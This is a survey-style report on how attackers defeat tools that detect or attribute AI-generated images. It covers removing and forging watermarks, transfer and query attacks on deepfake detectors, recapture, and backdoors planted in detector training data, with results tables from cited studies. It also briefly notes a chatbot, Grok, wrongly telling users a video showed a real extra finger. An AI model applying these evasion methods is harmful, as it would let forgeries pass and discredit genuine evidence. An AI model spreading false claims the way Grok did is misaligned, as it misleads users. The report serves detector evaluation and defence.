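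In September 2025, reporters asked President Trump about a video of someone throwing bags out of a White House window, and he called it "probably AI-generated". Smith (2025) reported for *Fortune* that White House staff had confirmed the video was real. The Durango Herald reported more cautiously that the press team had seemed to confirm it hours earlier. It also quoted Trump as saying, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI." That remark describes the liar's dividend, whatever Trump believed about the video.

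The Iran war of 2026 produced more serious cases. After a US strike hit a school in the city of Minab, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves. Some opposition accounts called it AI-generated, but later verification confirmed it was authentic. Alimardani and Rigot note that the Iranian state had long dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication.

People who want to discredit a picture sometimes supply technical evidence. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) examines "heatmaps" that an X user posted as evidence that press photographs of a bombed square in Tehran were AI-generated. Two specialists said the heatmaps did not resemble real forensic output, and one believed AI had produced them. A second photographer had captured the same scene seconds later from another position. In another case,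 an account declared a *New York Times* photograph fabricated after running a forensic method on a screenshot of an Instagram post instead of the original file. The account's thread drew more than 600,000 views.

None of these claims required a classifier to make an error, and a correct result can even help the person making the claim. In April 2024 someone used AI to add a third leg to an injured man in a genuine photograph from a Gaza hospital. People then circulated the altered version as proof that images of Palestinian victims were fake. A detector would have been right to flag that version, and its result could have been used to support the claim.

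Sometimes an automated tool adds its own error. In March 2026 a rumour spread that a video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, showed six fingers on one hand and was therefore AI-generated. Chowdhury (2026) reports in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* that after fact-checkers refuted the rumour, the chatbot Grok told users that the extra finger was real.

A forensic detector with no false positives would therefore not eliminate the liar's dividend. Young and colleagues argue that a digital signature on the original file is the only trustworthy protection against claims that real media is fake. But signatures could create a new excuse for denying real media if people start to dismiss files without them. C2PA warns against this in its assessment of potential harms, because some creators have legitimate reasons not to use its tools.

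### Crediting the wrong source

An attacker may want a tool to attribute media to a particular person, camera or generator, perhaps to damage a company's reputation or to claim someone else's work. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) found that adding a new watermark to an image can erase or overwhelm the existing one. Whoever marks the image last can then plausibly claim to have made it. *PGID* (2026) tested forged watermarks on several schemes and found that the schemes' standard detection method accepted nearly 100% of the forged images as watermarked. If a company relies on such a scheme, its detector could wrongly attribute forged images to the company's generator.

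The false information can also be about when an event happened. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who changes the unsigned date on a genuine photograph, so that an old disaster appears to be happening now or a current event appears to be old. A test that checks only the image and its source would miss the deception, because both are real.

*SPRINT* (Yao and Juarez, 2026) shows why evaluations of a tool that identifies sources need separate results for each attacker goal. SPRINT identifies which AI generator made an image. For each generator, the operator secretly selects 32 pixel values and trains a network on that generator's images to predict them from the whole image. To identify the source of a new image, SPRINT runs every network and picks the generator whose network makes the smallest error.

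Yao and Juarez tested SPRINT and seven public schemes on face images from twelve generators, using only images that each scheme had attributed to the correct generator before the attack. They count a removal attack as successful if the scheme then attributes the image to any other generator. A forgery attack succeeds only if the scheme attributes the image to the attacker's target, a wrong generator that the researchers picked at random for each image.

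| Scheme | Accuracy without attack | Removal success | Forgery success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang20 | 98.38% | 100.00% | 99.28% |
| Giudice21 | 93.57% | 100.00% | 99.83% |
| Durall20 | 80.11% | 95.93% | 58.83% |
| Song24-RGB | 64.24% | 95.36% | 12.56% |
| Nataraj19 | 91.98% | 91.14% | 8.92% |
| Song24-SL | 85.10% | 85.36% | 10.00% |
| Song24-Freq | 85.08% | 31.59% | 3.11% |
| SPRINT | 99.17% | 0.54% | 0.10% |

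Durall20 and Song24-RGB look equally weak against removal, but forgery succeeded almost five times as often against Durall20. Attackers could make Nataraj19 name the wrong generator nine times out of ten, although its forgery figure alone might make it look fairly secure. That figure is close to what chance would produce. If an attack spreads 91% of images at random across eleven wrong generators, about 8% will land on each.

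The SPRINT row is for a weaker attacker than the other rows. Yao and Juarez attacked the public schemes with full knowledge of how they worked, whereas the attacker on SPRINT knew the method but had to guess which pixel values the operator had selected.

### Making the origin unknowable

SPRINT always names one of its known generators in this experiment, so even a removal attack ends in a wrong attribution. Many tools can also report that they found nothing, and some attackers want this result. For example, an attacker might want to publish an AI image without a label and not care who gets credit for it.

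*MarkNull* (2026) tested removal attacks on Google's SynthID watermark with 20 images from Google's Imagen 3 generator. The watermark survived one of the comparison attacks but failed against more advanced ones. The sample is small, and the researchers had to use Google's Gemini chatbot to check for the watermark because the official detection code is not public. Still, Google has deployed SynthID widely, while most such research tests academic schemes.

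After an attacker successfully removes a watermark, the detector is correct to report "no watermark found", because the evidence has been destroyed. Evaluations should therefore measure the share of watermarked or signed files for which the tool can no longer report an origin.

Attackers can also hide only part of an image's origin. In the *PGID* experiments, a watermark called T2SMark often remained detectable after a removal attack, but the detector recovered only about half the bits of the watermark's hidden message correctly, which is no better than guessing. If that message identified a user's account, the attack would conceal the account, but an evaluator who counted only detections would record a failed attack because the tool still recognised the image as AI-generated.

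### Putting the checking service out of action

Young and colleagues suggest that an attacker might disable a validation service just before a time-sensitive disinformation campaign. A false story about a polling station, for instance, may need to go unchecked for only a few hours.

An operator can also withdraw its own service, as Nikon did in 2025. The company suspended its authenticity service on 5 September after confirming a problem, as reported in PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). It then decided to revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued, including those of photographers who had signed only genuine pictures, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Horshack, who exposed the flaw, had no apparent wish to shut the service down, but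 an attacker who did could try to provoke the same response.

If people review the tool's results, an attacker can overwhelm the reviewers even while the servers keep running. The researcher Tal Hagin, cited by anlen and Alimardani, observed that there was more AI content in the Iran war than even professional newsrooms could verify.

### Learning the tool's parameters or secrets

In April 2026 a software developer claimed to have worked out how SynthID marks images, and to be able to remove the watermark or insert it into other pictures. Google denied this (Weatherbed, 2026, *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*). The claim illustrates why attackers would value a watermarking system's secrets, which could help them hide an AI image's origin or discredit a real photograph.

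A public detector may reveal information with each answer it gives. Young and colleagues call exploiting these answers an "oracle attack". They advise operators to limit how often even trusted partners can query a forensic detector, and to withhold its confidence scores, which reveal much more than "real" or "fake". Engadget reports that Google limits users of its public SynthID detector to about ten checks a day for similar reasons.

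Yao and Juarez tested how a leak would affect SPRINT by giving the attacker some or all of the 32 secret pixel positions for each generator. Removal succeeded on 0.54% of images when the attacker had no positions, 1.20% with 8, 16.42% with 16, and 68.90% with all 32. Forgery reached 36.88% with all 32. The amount of information leaked does not reliably indicate the damage on its own, so an evaluator should also measure how much the leak improves the attacker's chances of achieving their other goals.

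### What to measure for each goal

| Attacker's goal | What the evaluator should measure |
|---|---|
| Pass a fake as genuine | False negatives: the share of attacked fakes that the tool accepts |
| Make genuine media look fake | False positives: the share of attacked genuine items that the tool flags; also how often viewers misread an accurate label |
| Credit the wrong source | Wrong attributions, with those to a source the attacker chose counted separately |
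| Make the origin unknowable | The share of marked or signed files for which the tool can no longer report the origin |
| Put the service out of action | Uptime and response time during an attack, and time to recover |
| Learn parameters or secrets | Information leaked, and the resulting rise in the success of other attacks |

The liar's dividend fits only partly into this table. Counting false positives captures the cases where a tool wrongly supports a false accusation. An evaluator would have to study the people who see a correct result to learn whether it persuades any of them to reject a false accusation.

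Most evasion tests alter fakes and count how many the tool misses. These tests contain no genuine photographs altered by an attacker, so they cannot measure how many of those the tool would flag as fake. Adding unaltered photographs gives the ordinary false positive rate but does not measure the effect of attacks on genuine media.

A change that makes a detector harder to evade can also make it easier to get genuine media flagged as fake, which an evasion test would not measure. Suppose a detector gives a fake a score of 0.70 and a genuine photograph a score of 0.35, and flags anything at or above 0.65. An attacker has to lower the fake's score by just over 0.05 to pass it as genuine, or raise the photograph's score by 0.30 to get it flagged. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.38, the fake's score has to fall by more than 0.32, but the photograph's has to rise by only 0.03.

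## What might an attacker know, and how much does it matter?

"Black-box" is the least informative of the usual labels for an attacker's knowledge, because it covers both attackers who can query the detector and those who cannot. Mavali and colleagues use it for both, while Eddoubi and colleagues use it only for attackers who never query the detector.

Black-box attacks can differ greatly in their effect. When Mavali and colleagues attacked four detectors with at most 500 queries, the average AUC fell from 0.875 to 0.738. It fell to 0.001 when they made no queries and instead prepared the changes for each target on the other three detectors. Both attacks count as black-box, so readers can't tell from that label alone which kind was tested.

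### A ladder of knowledge

An evaluator can keep these cases apart with a ladder of six steps:

| What the attacker has | What it allows | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| Full parameters | Calculating exactly how each pixel affects the score | White-box |
| Architecture or training data only | Training a surrogate that closely resembles the real detector | Grey-box |
| Scores from queries | Measuring whether a small change helped | Black-box |
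| Labels from queries | Seeing when a change crosses the threshold | Black-box |
| No access, but a surrogate detector | Preparing changes offline that may carry over | Black-box or no-access |
| Nothing | Ordinary processing, such as compression | Often none |

An attacker who has the detector's parameters can calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel value would affect the score. One calculation covers all 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Attackers without the parameters have to estimate the gradient or use one from another detector.

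An attacker who has only the architecture or the training data can build a surrogate detector and calculate its gradient instead. Changes that work on the surrogate often work on the real detector too, because detectors trained for the same task tend to rely on similar traces. Researchers call this a transfer attack. An attacker with no access can try this with any detector they can train or download, but won't know how closely it resembles the real one.

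A detector's score reveals more to an attacker than a label does. If a small change lowers a fake's score from 0.93 to 0.91, the attacker learns that the change helps, even though the detector still flags the image. With labels alone, the attacker sees "fake" both times and can't tell whether the change helped.

Even ordinary processing can help an attacker who knows nothing about the tool. In Mavali and colleagues' tests, the harshest processing lowered the average AUC from 0.875 to 0.666.

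The ladder ranks attackers by what they know about the real detector, not by how much damage they do. In that study, attackers with no access did far more damage than attackers with queries. Mavali and colleagues attribute the query attackers' weak results to the small query budget and the sampling method. One attacker can also fit several steps at once, for example by training a surrogate and then checking the results with a few queries.

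### What a detector can keep secret

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key. Security engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle to systems in general. They assume that attackers know the design, and they rely only on keeping a key secret. A key suits this purpose because its owner can choose it at random and replace it easily, and because knowing one key doesn't help an attacker work out another.

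A forensic detector usually has no key, although a watermark can have one. The operator can keep the detector's parameters, training data and threshold secret, but these are poor substitutes for a key. Replacing the parameters means retraining, which took Eddoubi and colleagues up to 18 hours per detector on four high-end graphics processors. An attacker can also learn a good deal about one detector from another, since both are trained to recognise the traces of similar generators, and this is why transfer attacks work.

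Much of a detector may also be public. UnivFD, for example, is a simple classifier on top of CLIP, a freely available network trained on images paired with text. An operator using UnivFD can therefore keep only the classifier secret.

### Carlini and Farid's experiment

Carlini and Farid (2020) ran the founding experiment on this question in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*. They wrote that "security through obscurity" is not a valid defence, which is essentially Kerckhoffs's principle, though they did not name it. Even their least informed attacker knows that a detector is in place and roughly what kind it is.

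Their main target was a neural network by Wang and colleagues, trained on images from a single generator but able to recognise images from ten others. This is the older detector that later did no better than chance on newer images in Eddoubi and colleagues' study. In 2020 it looked strong. Its AUC was 0.95 across almost all the generators of the time and 0.97 on a collection of 94,036 images, and it stayed above 0.94 after compression and blurring. Carlini and Farid attacked a random sample of 10,000 fakes, along with new images from a generator called StyleGAN:

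| Attacker's access | Permitted change | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full parameters | The lowest-order bit of each pixel | 0.97 | 0.0005 |
| Full parameters | One visible patch covering 1% of the image | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| Full parameters | One fixed setting inside the generator | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Own surrogate, no access to the target | At most 1 step in 255 per pixel value | 0.96 | 0.22 |

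Carlini and Farid used the detector's parameters to choose which pixels to alter, then changed only the lowest-order bit, the smallest change an ordinary image file can record. Altering 1% of the pixels got half of the fakes accepted as real, and altering 4% got 89.7% accepted. This detector was unusually fragile. A network of the same design that sorts photographs of everyday objects failed only when the changes were roughly ten times larger.

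The patch and the generator setting each had to work on every image, so they did less damage than the bit changes, which were calculated separately for each image. But a forger could reuse the patch or the setting with no further effort. The generator setting is also an example of what Böhme and Kirchner call an integrated attack.

For the attack without access, Carlini and Farid trained a smaller and less accurate detector, with an AUC of 0.85. Image changes prepared on this surrogate lowered the target detector's AUC to 0.22, well below chance. Both detectors were trained on images from the same generator, and both networks belonged to the same family. That puts the attacker close to the second step of the ladder, with a good idea of the training data and architecture. Carlini and Farid consider this their most realistic attack, but someone who had guessed wrong about both the data and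 the architecture might have done much worse.

The experiment also covered the reverse goal, making genuine images look fake. Even with full access to the detector's parameters, Carlini and Farid had to alter just under 7% of a genuine image's pixels before the detector flagged half of such images, compared with 1% for fakes. They found it somewhat surprising that genuine images required more changes, and this does not hold for every detector. Mavali and colleagues attacked the commercial detector HIVE, at its suggested threshold, with high-resolution images from the Chameleon dataset. Raising the limit on changes to each pixel value from 4 to 8 steps in 255 caused more false alarms but fewer missed fakes, as HIVE's accuracy fell from 82.0% to 69.4% on genuine images and recovered from 72.0% to 82.0% on fakes. An attacker without access to the detector cannot tell whether their changes are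 raising or lowering its score.

Some attackers don't need to alter their images. Carlini and Farid describe someone who wants a convincing profile picture and doesn't care whose face is in it. If the platform's detector catches 90% of generated portraits, this person needs ten uploads on average to get one through. They only need the detector's labels, which show which pictures the platform accepted.

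### Newer detectors and the choice of surrogate

Newer detectors do no better against an attacker who knows all their parameters. Eddoubi and colleagues attacked seven detectors, four of which they had retrained on newer images. On unaltered images, the seven had AUCs between 0.73 and 0.99. The table gives each detector's AUC after the attack changed pixel values in both real and fake images by at most 16 out of 255. "Best" and "worst" mean best and worst for the attacker.

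| Detector under attack | Built on | Its own parameters | Best single surrogate | Worst single surrogate | Six surrogates together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | CLIP | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| RINE | CLIP | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| DRCT-CLIP | CLIP | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| DRCT-ConvNeXt | Convolutional network | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Corvi | Convolutional network | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
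| Wang | Convolutional network | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| LaDeDa | Convolutional network, small patches | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

An attacker with no access to the detector can do almost as much damage as one with full access if they choose a good surrogate, but may do hardly any with a poor one. The results depend mostly on how similarly the surrogate and the target are built. Changes prepared on a CLIP-based detector worked well on the other CLIP-based detectors but barely affected Corvi and Wang, which are convolutional networks that analyse an image through small local filters. Knowing the target's architecture family therefore helps an attacker a lot when they have only one surrogate.

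Knowing which family the target detector belongs to helps an attacker much less if they have several surrogates. Using the six surrogates together lowered every detector's AUC to 0.36 or less, and the attacker didn't need to know the target's family. The detectors were all published, so collecting six takes some skill but no inside information.

The results on the seven detectors may overstate how well this attack works, because for most of them the surrogates included a closely related detector. Eddoubi and colleagues also used all seven to prepare images and tested these on detectors that had played no part in the attack. The AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.15 for OmniAID and from 0.93 to 0.34 for DDA. Three other independently trained detectors were less affected, with AUCs falling from between 0.70 and 0.89 to between 0.56 and 0.67. The AUCs of four simple classifiers that the team had trained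 on top of other public networks fell only to between 0.65 and 0.75.

In *Transferable Dual-Domain Feature Importance Attack against AI-Generated Image Detector*, Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025) found similarly uneven results when they used UnivFD as the only surrogate. The attack cut accuracy from 86.1% to 37.7% on RINE, which extends UnivFD's design, but only from 59.9% to 54.7% on a detector by Rajan and colleagues. That detector was already close to guessing on these images, so the small drop doesn't show that it resists the attack well.

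### When attacker and defender use different data

An attacker may be wrong about a detector's training data as well as its architecture. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) separates the two by adapting the DUMB framework, short for "Dataset soUrces, Model architecture and Balance". The framework sorts transfer attacks by whether attacker and defender share a dataset, an architecture and a class balance. The paper holds class balance constant and varies the other two.

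They trained five detectors of manipulated faces on one dataset, FaceForensics++, and attacked them with three methods, changing each pixel value by at most 9 steps in 255. Their strongest method caused the following error rates:

| Where the attacker prepared the changes | Images from FaceForensics++ | Images from another dataset, Celeb-DF-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| On the detector itself | 99.6% | 65.1% |
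| On a detector with a different architecture | 89.8% | 66.7% |

Losing access to the architecture lowered the attacker's success rate by about ten percentage points on familiar images and not at all on unfamiliar ones. Changing the dataset lowered it much more, but attacks still succeeded about two-thirds of the time. Serrano and colleagues take this as evidence that attackers don't need the defender's data.

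The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The team trained every detector, including the surrogates, on FaceForensics++ and changed only the source of the attacked images. An attacker who had to train a surrogate on different data could do worse. The error rates also include any images that the detector would have got wrong without the attack. Even without an attack, the detectors were weaker on Celeb-DF-V2, with an average AUC of 79.8% compared with 95.4% on FaceForensics++, so some of the errors in the right-hand column probably weren't caused by the attack.

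### Detectors built from public parts

Demchenko and colleagues argue that the white-box and black-box labels don't work for training-free detectors. These detectors judge an image by how accurately a generator's autoencoder rebuilds it, and they have no trained classifier whose parameters an operator could hide. Anyone who made the fake with an openly available generator already has the autoencoder.

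The defender does best when their set of autoencoders includes the one that produced the fake, because that autoencoder should give the lowest error. But the attacker then has white-box access to the autoencoder that matters most for detection. If the set doesn't include that autoencoder, the detector may miss the fake without any attack. Another autoencoder in the set may still rebuild the image well enough to expose it, and then the attacker needs changes prepared on their own autoencoder to also work against that one.

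Demchenko and colleagues tested this on 300 fakes and 100 real photographs. They ran all three detectors on the same altered images, without tailoring the changes to any of them. Detection was generally no better than chance once the changes reached 3 or 4 steps in 255. Changes prepared on one autoencoder also worked against detectors that used a different one, so an operator would gain little by hiding which autoencoders are in the set.

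Demchenko and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may work less well for attackers who use a closed commercial generator, because they don't have its autoencoder. The attack still worked on images from Midjourney, a closed service, when the team used the autoencoder from the openly available Stable Diffusion 2. The detector RDD has a second component based on how well a generator can remove noise from the image. This component became more reliable as the attacker's changes grew, and switching it on weakened the attack, at least on the 100 Midjourney images tested.

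This attacker doesn't fit any single step of the ladder, because they have the parameters of the most important component but may know nothing about the threshold or the other autoencoders. For such detectors, an evaluator has to list what the attacker knows about each component.

### Scores, labels and the number of queries

Attackers may not need a good surrogate if they can query the detector often enough. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) focuses on attackers who receive scores because they are generally stronger than those who receive only labels. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), powerful attacks can succeed with dozens of queries when the system returns scores, whereas attacks that rely on labels need thousands. Both papers study image classifiers in general. Attacks on forensic detectors could need fewer queries, given how small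 the changes were that defeated Carlini and Farid's target.

An attacker who sees only a classifier's labels can make up for most of the missing information by using a surrogate model. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), attacking a classifier of everyday objects that returned only labels took an average of 10,522 queries per image. Starting from changes prepared on a surrogate reduced the average to 2,350, and half of the images needed no more than 12. A limit of ten checks a day, like the one on Google's public watermark detector, would delay a 12-query attack by only a day.

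Levy and Liebmann (2024), in *Nearly Solved?*, tried a score-based attack on two forensic detectors as part of a university course. With about 1,010 queries per batch of images, the attack made LaDeDa miss roughly 70% of the fakes it had previously caught, but made a CLIP-based detector miss only about 30% of the fakes it had caught. Neither detector was very accurate on this material before the attack.

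Their ranking is the opposite of the one in Eddoubi and colleagues' transfer tests, where LaDeDa was the most resistant to attacks made with the six surrogates and the CLIP-based detectors' performance dropped the most. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different images and different CLIP-based detectors, but it gives buyers reason to doubt that the detector most resistant to one kind of attacker will also be the most resistant to another.

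### Secrecy as a defence

Forensic researchers have tried to give detectors something closer to a secret key. In *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection*, Chen, Tondi and colleagues (2018) designed a detector that uses a random subset of 686 statistical features that reveal editing. They assumed that the attacker knows the architecture, the training data and all 686 features, but doesn't know which ones the detector uses and cannot query it.

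An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose a detector adds up ten features, each of which equals 1 for an edited image, and flags the image if the total is above 0. An attacker who wants to change as little as possible might lower three features to −3 each, which brings the total to −2, so the image passes. Now suppose the detector uses only five of the ten features, chosen at random. If those five include at most one altered feature, the total is 5 or 1 and the detector still flags the image. If they include two or three, the image passes. Exactly half of the possible subsets catch the forgery. The attacker can improve these odds by altering more features, but this changes the image more.

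In the experiments, attacks always succeeded against detectors that used all 686 features. Against detectors that used 20 random features, attacks on the image itself succeeded 29% to 59% of the time, depending on the kind of editing and how far past the threshold the attacker aimed. Without an attack, these detectors missed at most 1.3% of edited images. The paper's headline figure, a success rate below 40%, applies to attackers who aimed less far past the threshold. Chen and colleagues suggest that even this partial protection could deter an attacker who must be sure of success.

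The method is now mainly of historical interest because most modern detectors learn their own features, so the designer has no list to choose from. It also works only if the attacker can't work out the subset by querying the detector. The attribution tool SPRINT relies on a similar secret, and it lost most of its resistance to removal attacks when the attacker knew the whole secret.

Young and colleagues recommend controlling access instead. They advise operators to limit queries, withhold scores and serve only partners whose identity they know, since an anonymous attacker could get around a query limit by opening several accounts. They also note that attackers can easily trick a detector whose strategy has become public.

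These restrictions make querying harder, but they do nothing against an attacker who works entirely on surrogates. Mavali and colleagues attacked HIVE this way, preparing their images on four published detectors and using HIVE's website only to measure the result. Eddoubi and colleagues did the same on a smaller scale with 50 AI-generated images. The commercial detector Sightengine caught 66% of them before the attack and none afterwards, while HIVE's detection rate fell from 60% to 44%.

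To defend against surrogates, developers have to make the detector itself harder to fool. They usually do this through adversarial training, which means adding attacked images to the training data with their correct labels. Young and colleagues report that this lowered the success rate of a black-box attack on one of Microsoft's detectors from 41% to 2%. They give this result in a footnote, without stating which kind of black-box access the attacker had, how much the images could change or whether the attacker adapted to the retrained detector. Despite the large drop, they say only that they expect such training to help prevent "less sophisticated attacks".

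Serrano and colleagues' experiments suggest that a result like this may not extend to unfamiliar images. They retrained their five detectors on attacked images from all three methods and all five architectures. When attacker and defender had different architectures, the attacks' average success rate on FaceForensics++ fell from 68.7% to 6.2%, an improvement similar in size to Microsoft's. On Celeb-DF-V2 it rose slightly, from 55.8% to 57.0%. The detectors had apparently learned to resist the attacks they trained on only when those attacks were applied to the kind of images they trained on. When the strongest attack was left out of the training, it succeeded 72.9% of the time with a different architecture and unfamiliar images, compared with 66.7% against detectors that had received no adversarial training.

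## What can an attacker do, and what limits them?

An attacker's success depends on capability as well as knowledge. Someone who knows all of a detector's parameters can still fail if they may alter only a few pixels, and someone who knows nothing about the detector may succeed by using a generator that was not covered in its training data. Tests of forensic detectors usually express capability as a cap on how far each pixel value may move. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected that real attackers seldom have to obey such a cap.

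### What may the attacker submit?

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers into five categories by their "action space", the range of inputs they can submit. The examples below apply these categories to authenticity tools.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Media example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given item, changed so slightly that nobody can tell it from the original | A famous news photograph, altered so that a detector flags it although anyone can compare it with the agency's copy |
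| Content-preserving perturbation | A given item, changed in any way that keeps its content | A fake video of a politician taking a bribe, which the attacker may crop or recolour while the politician stays recognisable |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks ordinary to a person | A generated portrait for a fake profile, where any face will do |
| Content-constrained input | Anything with the required content | Any picture that appears to show a fire at a particular polling station |
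| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Random noise that a detector calls a genuine photograph, which someone posts to ridicule the detector |

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to make an indistinguishable change, and found no compelling case. One of their examples of a content-preserving attack is an illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match. The viewers want the attack to succeed, so they will put up with obvious cropping. Subtlety often helps an attacker, but if a subtle change fails, they can make a larger one or start from another picture.

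People who make fakes have this freedom because viewers have no original to compare them with. If a forger generates a picture of a bribe and then brightens it to get it past a detector, viewers see only the brightened version. They can judge whether it looks like a photograph, but not how much the forger changed it. Small changes matter more when the original is public, as with the news photograph, but copies of a well-known photograph circulate in many sizes and qualities, so a slight difference would attract little attention.

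### Perturbation budgets

A perturbation budget can be written as a set A(x) of everything the threat model allows the attacker to submit in place of an item x. If s is the detector's "fake" score and τ is its threshold, a successful evasion is any x′ in A(x) with s(x′) < τ. An attacker who wants a genuine item flagged needs s(x′) ≥ τ instead. For the last three action spaces in the table, A doesn't depend on x, because the attacker doesn't start from a particular item.

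Most papers define A(x) as all images within a distance ε of x, and measure the distance with a norm. The 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Three norms are common:

- L0 counts how many values change (some papers count pixels instead).
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value.

Many papers rescale the values from 0 to 1, so a limit of 16 steps appears as 16/255, or about 0.063. The table gives the size of four invented changes.

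| Change to the image | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value rises by 8 steps | 150,528 | 3,104 | 8 |
| Every value rises or falls by 8 steps at random | 150,528 | 3,104 | 8 |
| A white square of 7 by 7 pixels turns black | 147 | 3,092 | 255 |
| Black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, shift by one pixel | 150,528 | 98,935 | 255 |

The first two changes are the same size in every norm, but one makes the picture slightly brighter and the other covers it in grain. The black square is about as large as either in L2, but it leaves nearly the whole picture untouched. The shifted stripes look the same as before, yet the shift is the largest possible change to an image of this size in every norm. Stripes are an extreme case, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that moving most images by a single pixel is a large change in any norm and a subtle one to a viewer. They add that whether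 people notice a change also depends on how long they look and whether they are searching for differences.

Norms make experiments easy to repeat and compare, but a system can resist every known attack within a norm and still fail under looser rules. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defended classifier of handwritten digits at the time, which other researchers had repeatedly failed to break within its L∞ limit. When they altered only the background and left the digit readable, the classifier got every image wrong. They also drew a line across the image at random, and needed a median of six queries to find an error.

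### Choosing or customising the generator

A forger can also change the generator that makes the image. *An Analysis of Recent Advances in Deepfake Image Detection* (Abdullah, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2024) counted more than 3,000 public, user-customised variants of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Many users customise it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs only a consumer graphics card because it trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the rest of the generator unchanged. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that most of the variants made for deepfakes and shared on the site Civitai used LoRA.

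Abdullah and colleagues studied eight detectors, seven of which could handle pictures of any subject. They retrained these seven on images from one popular variant of Stable Diffusion and tested them on 1,000 images from each of 16 others. On average, recall, the share of fakes a detector caught, fell by 19.69% to 53.92% of its starting value, depending on the detector. The least affected was DCT, which looks for frequency patterns, and its recall still dropped from 88.8% to about 71%. The makers of these 16 variants wanted sharper, brighter or more realistic pictures and were not trying to evade detection.

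Results on newer generators vary even more. In *LoRC* (2026), ten detectors caught between 0.3% and 98.6% of images from the generator Qwen-Image. One of the ten caught 86.2% of images from a later version, Qwen-Image-2512, but only 2.1% from another generator, LongCat-Image. A forger who can choose between generators therefore has an advantage, and the best choice may not be the most advanced one. *Fooling the Watchers* (2025) describes an attacker who changes only the text prompt and checks each result with the detector PatchCraft. PatchCraft recognised most images from the more advanced generators but missed many from the weaker flux-dev within the first 100 attempts.

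Detector developers have narrowed this advantage. In *Where Detectors Fail*, Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) adjusted a generator to produce realistic images that their detector missed, then trained the detector on those images. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on real and fake images, rose by 14.6% for one detector and 6.5% for another across seven test sets. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) got good results with less effort by putting a simple classifier on top of DINOv3, a recent general-purpose image model. This classifier averaged 94.0% accuracy on four collections of images from social media and the web, while most specialised detectors scored between 52% and 64%.

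Zhou and colleagues' classifier copes with images from unfamiliar generators, though they trained it on only one old generator's images. But classifiers of this kind did poorly when only part of a picture was synthetic. An attacker who alters one region of a real photograph may therefore get past a detector that would catch a fully generated image.

### Recapture

Photographing a screen, or printing a picture and scanning it, produces a new file that really did come from a camera or scanner. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, measured what this does to detectors. They took 10,000 real and 10,000 AI-generated images, sent them through messaging and social media platforms two to six times, and separately recaptured them from prints, screens and projections. These are the shares of fakes that five of their 17 detectors caught:

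| Detector | Original files | After sharing | After recapture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 98.29% | 0.88% | 2.29% |
| DNF | 90.62% | 90.98% | 0.05% |
| DIRE | 89.72% | 90.34% | 1.42% |
| DRCT-ConvB | 93.52% | 92.82% | 64.34% |
| AIDE | 78.95% | 74.72% | 76.04% |

Recapture lowered the figure for 16 of the 17 detectors, although nobody had tailored it to any of them. Repeated sharing barely affected DNF and DIRE, so a test limited to compression and resizing would not have revealed their weakness to recapture. DNF classified 99.98% of the recaptured real images correctly, but only because it labeled nearly every image real.

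But recapture leaves its own traces. The classifier in *Mitigating S-RAHA* (2026) distinguished original photographs from recaptured ones with 98.89% accuracy on 450 test images. An operator could use such a classifier to send recaptured files to a human reviewer, but shouldn't treat those files as fakes. People have ordinary reasons to photograph a newspaper page, a slide or a poster, and their photographs may be the only copies a fact-checker can get.

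### Contaminating the training data

Some attackers can act before the detector exists. Many developers train on public datasets that other people assembled, and a dishonest supplier could plant a backdoor in one. The detector works normally except on images that contain a hidden pattern, called a trigger, for which it gives the result the supplier chose. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only kind in the literature that require control of both the training data and the media submitted later.

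Yuan, Dong and Li (2025), in *Where the Devil Hides*, planted backdoors in eight detectors of fake faces. Their attacker can alter part of the training data but knows nothing about the detector's architecture or training settings. A secret passcode determines the trigger, so a supplier could sell access to the backdoor. The trigger worked on at least 98.84% of test images when the attacker could also give images false labels, and on 90.10% to 97.68% when the labels had to stay correct. The detectors' accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 95%, so a held-out test on such images would not have revealed the backdoor.

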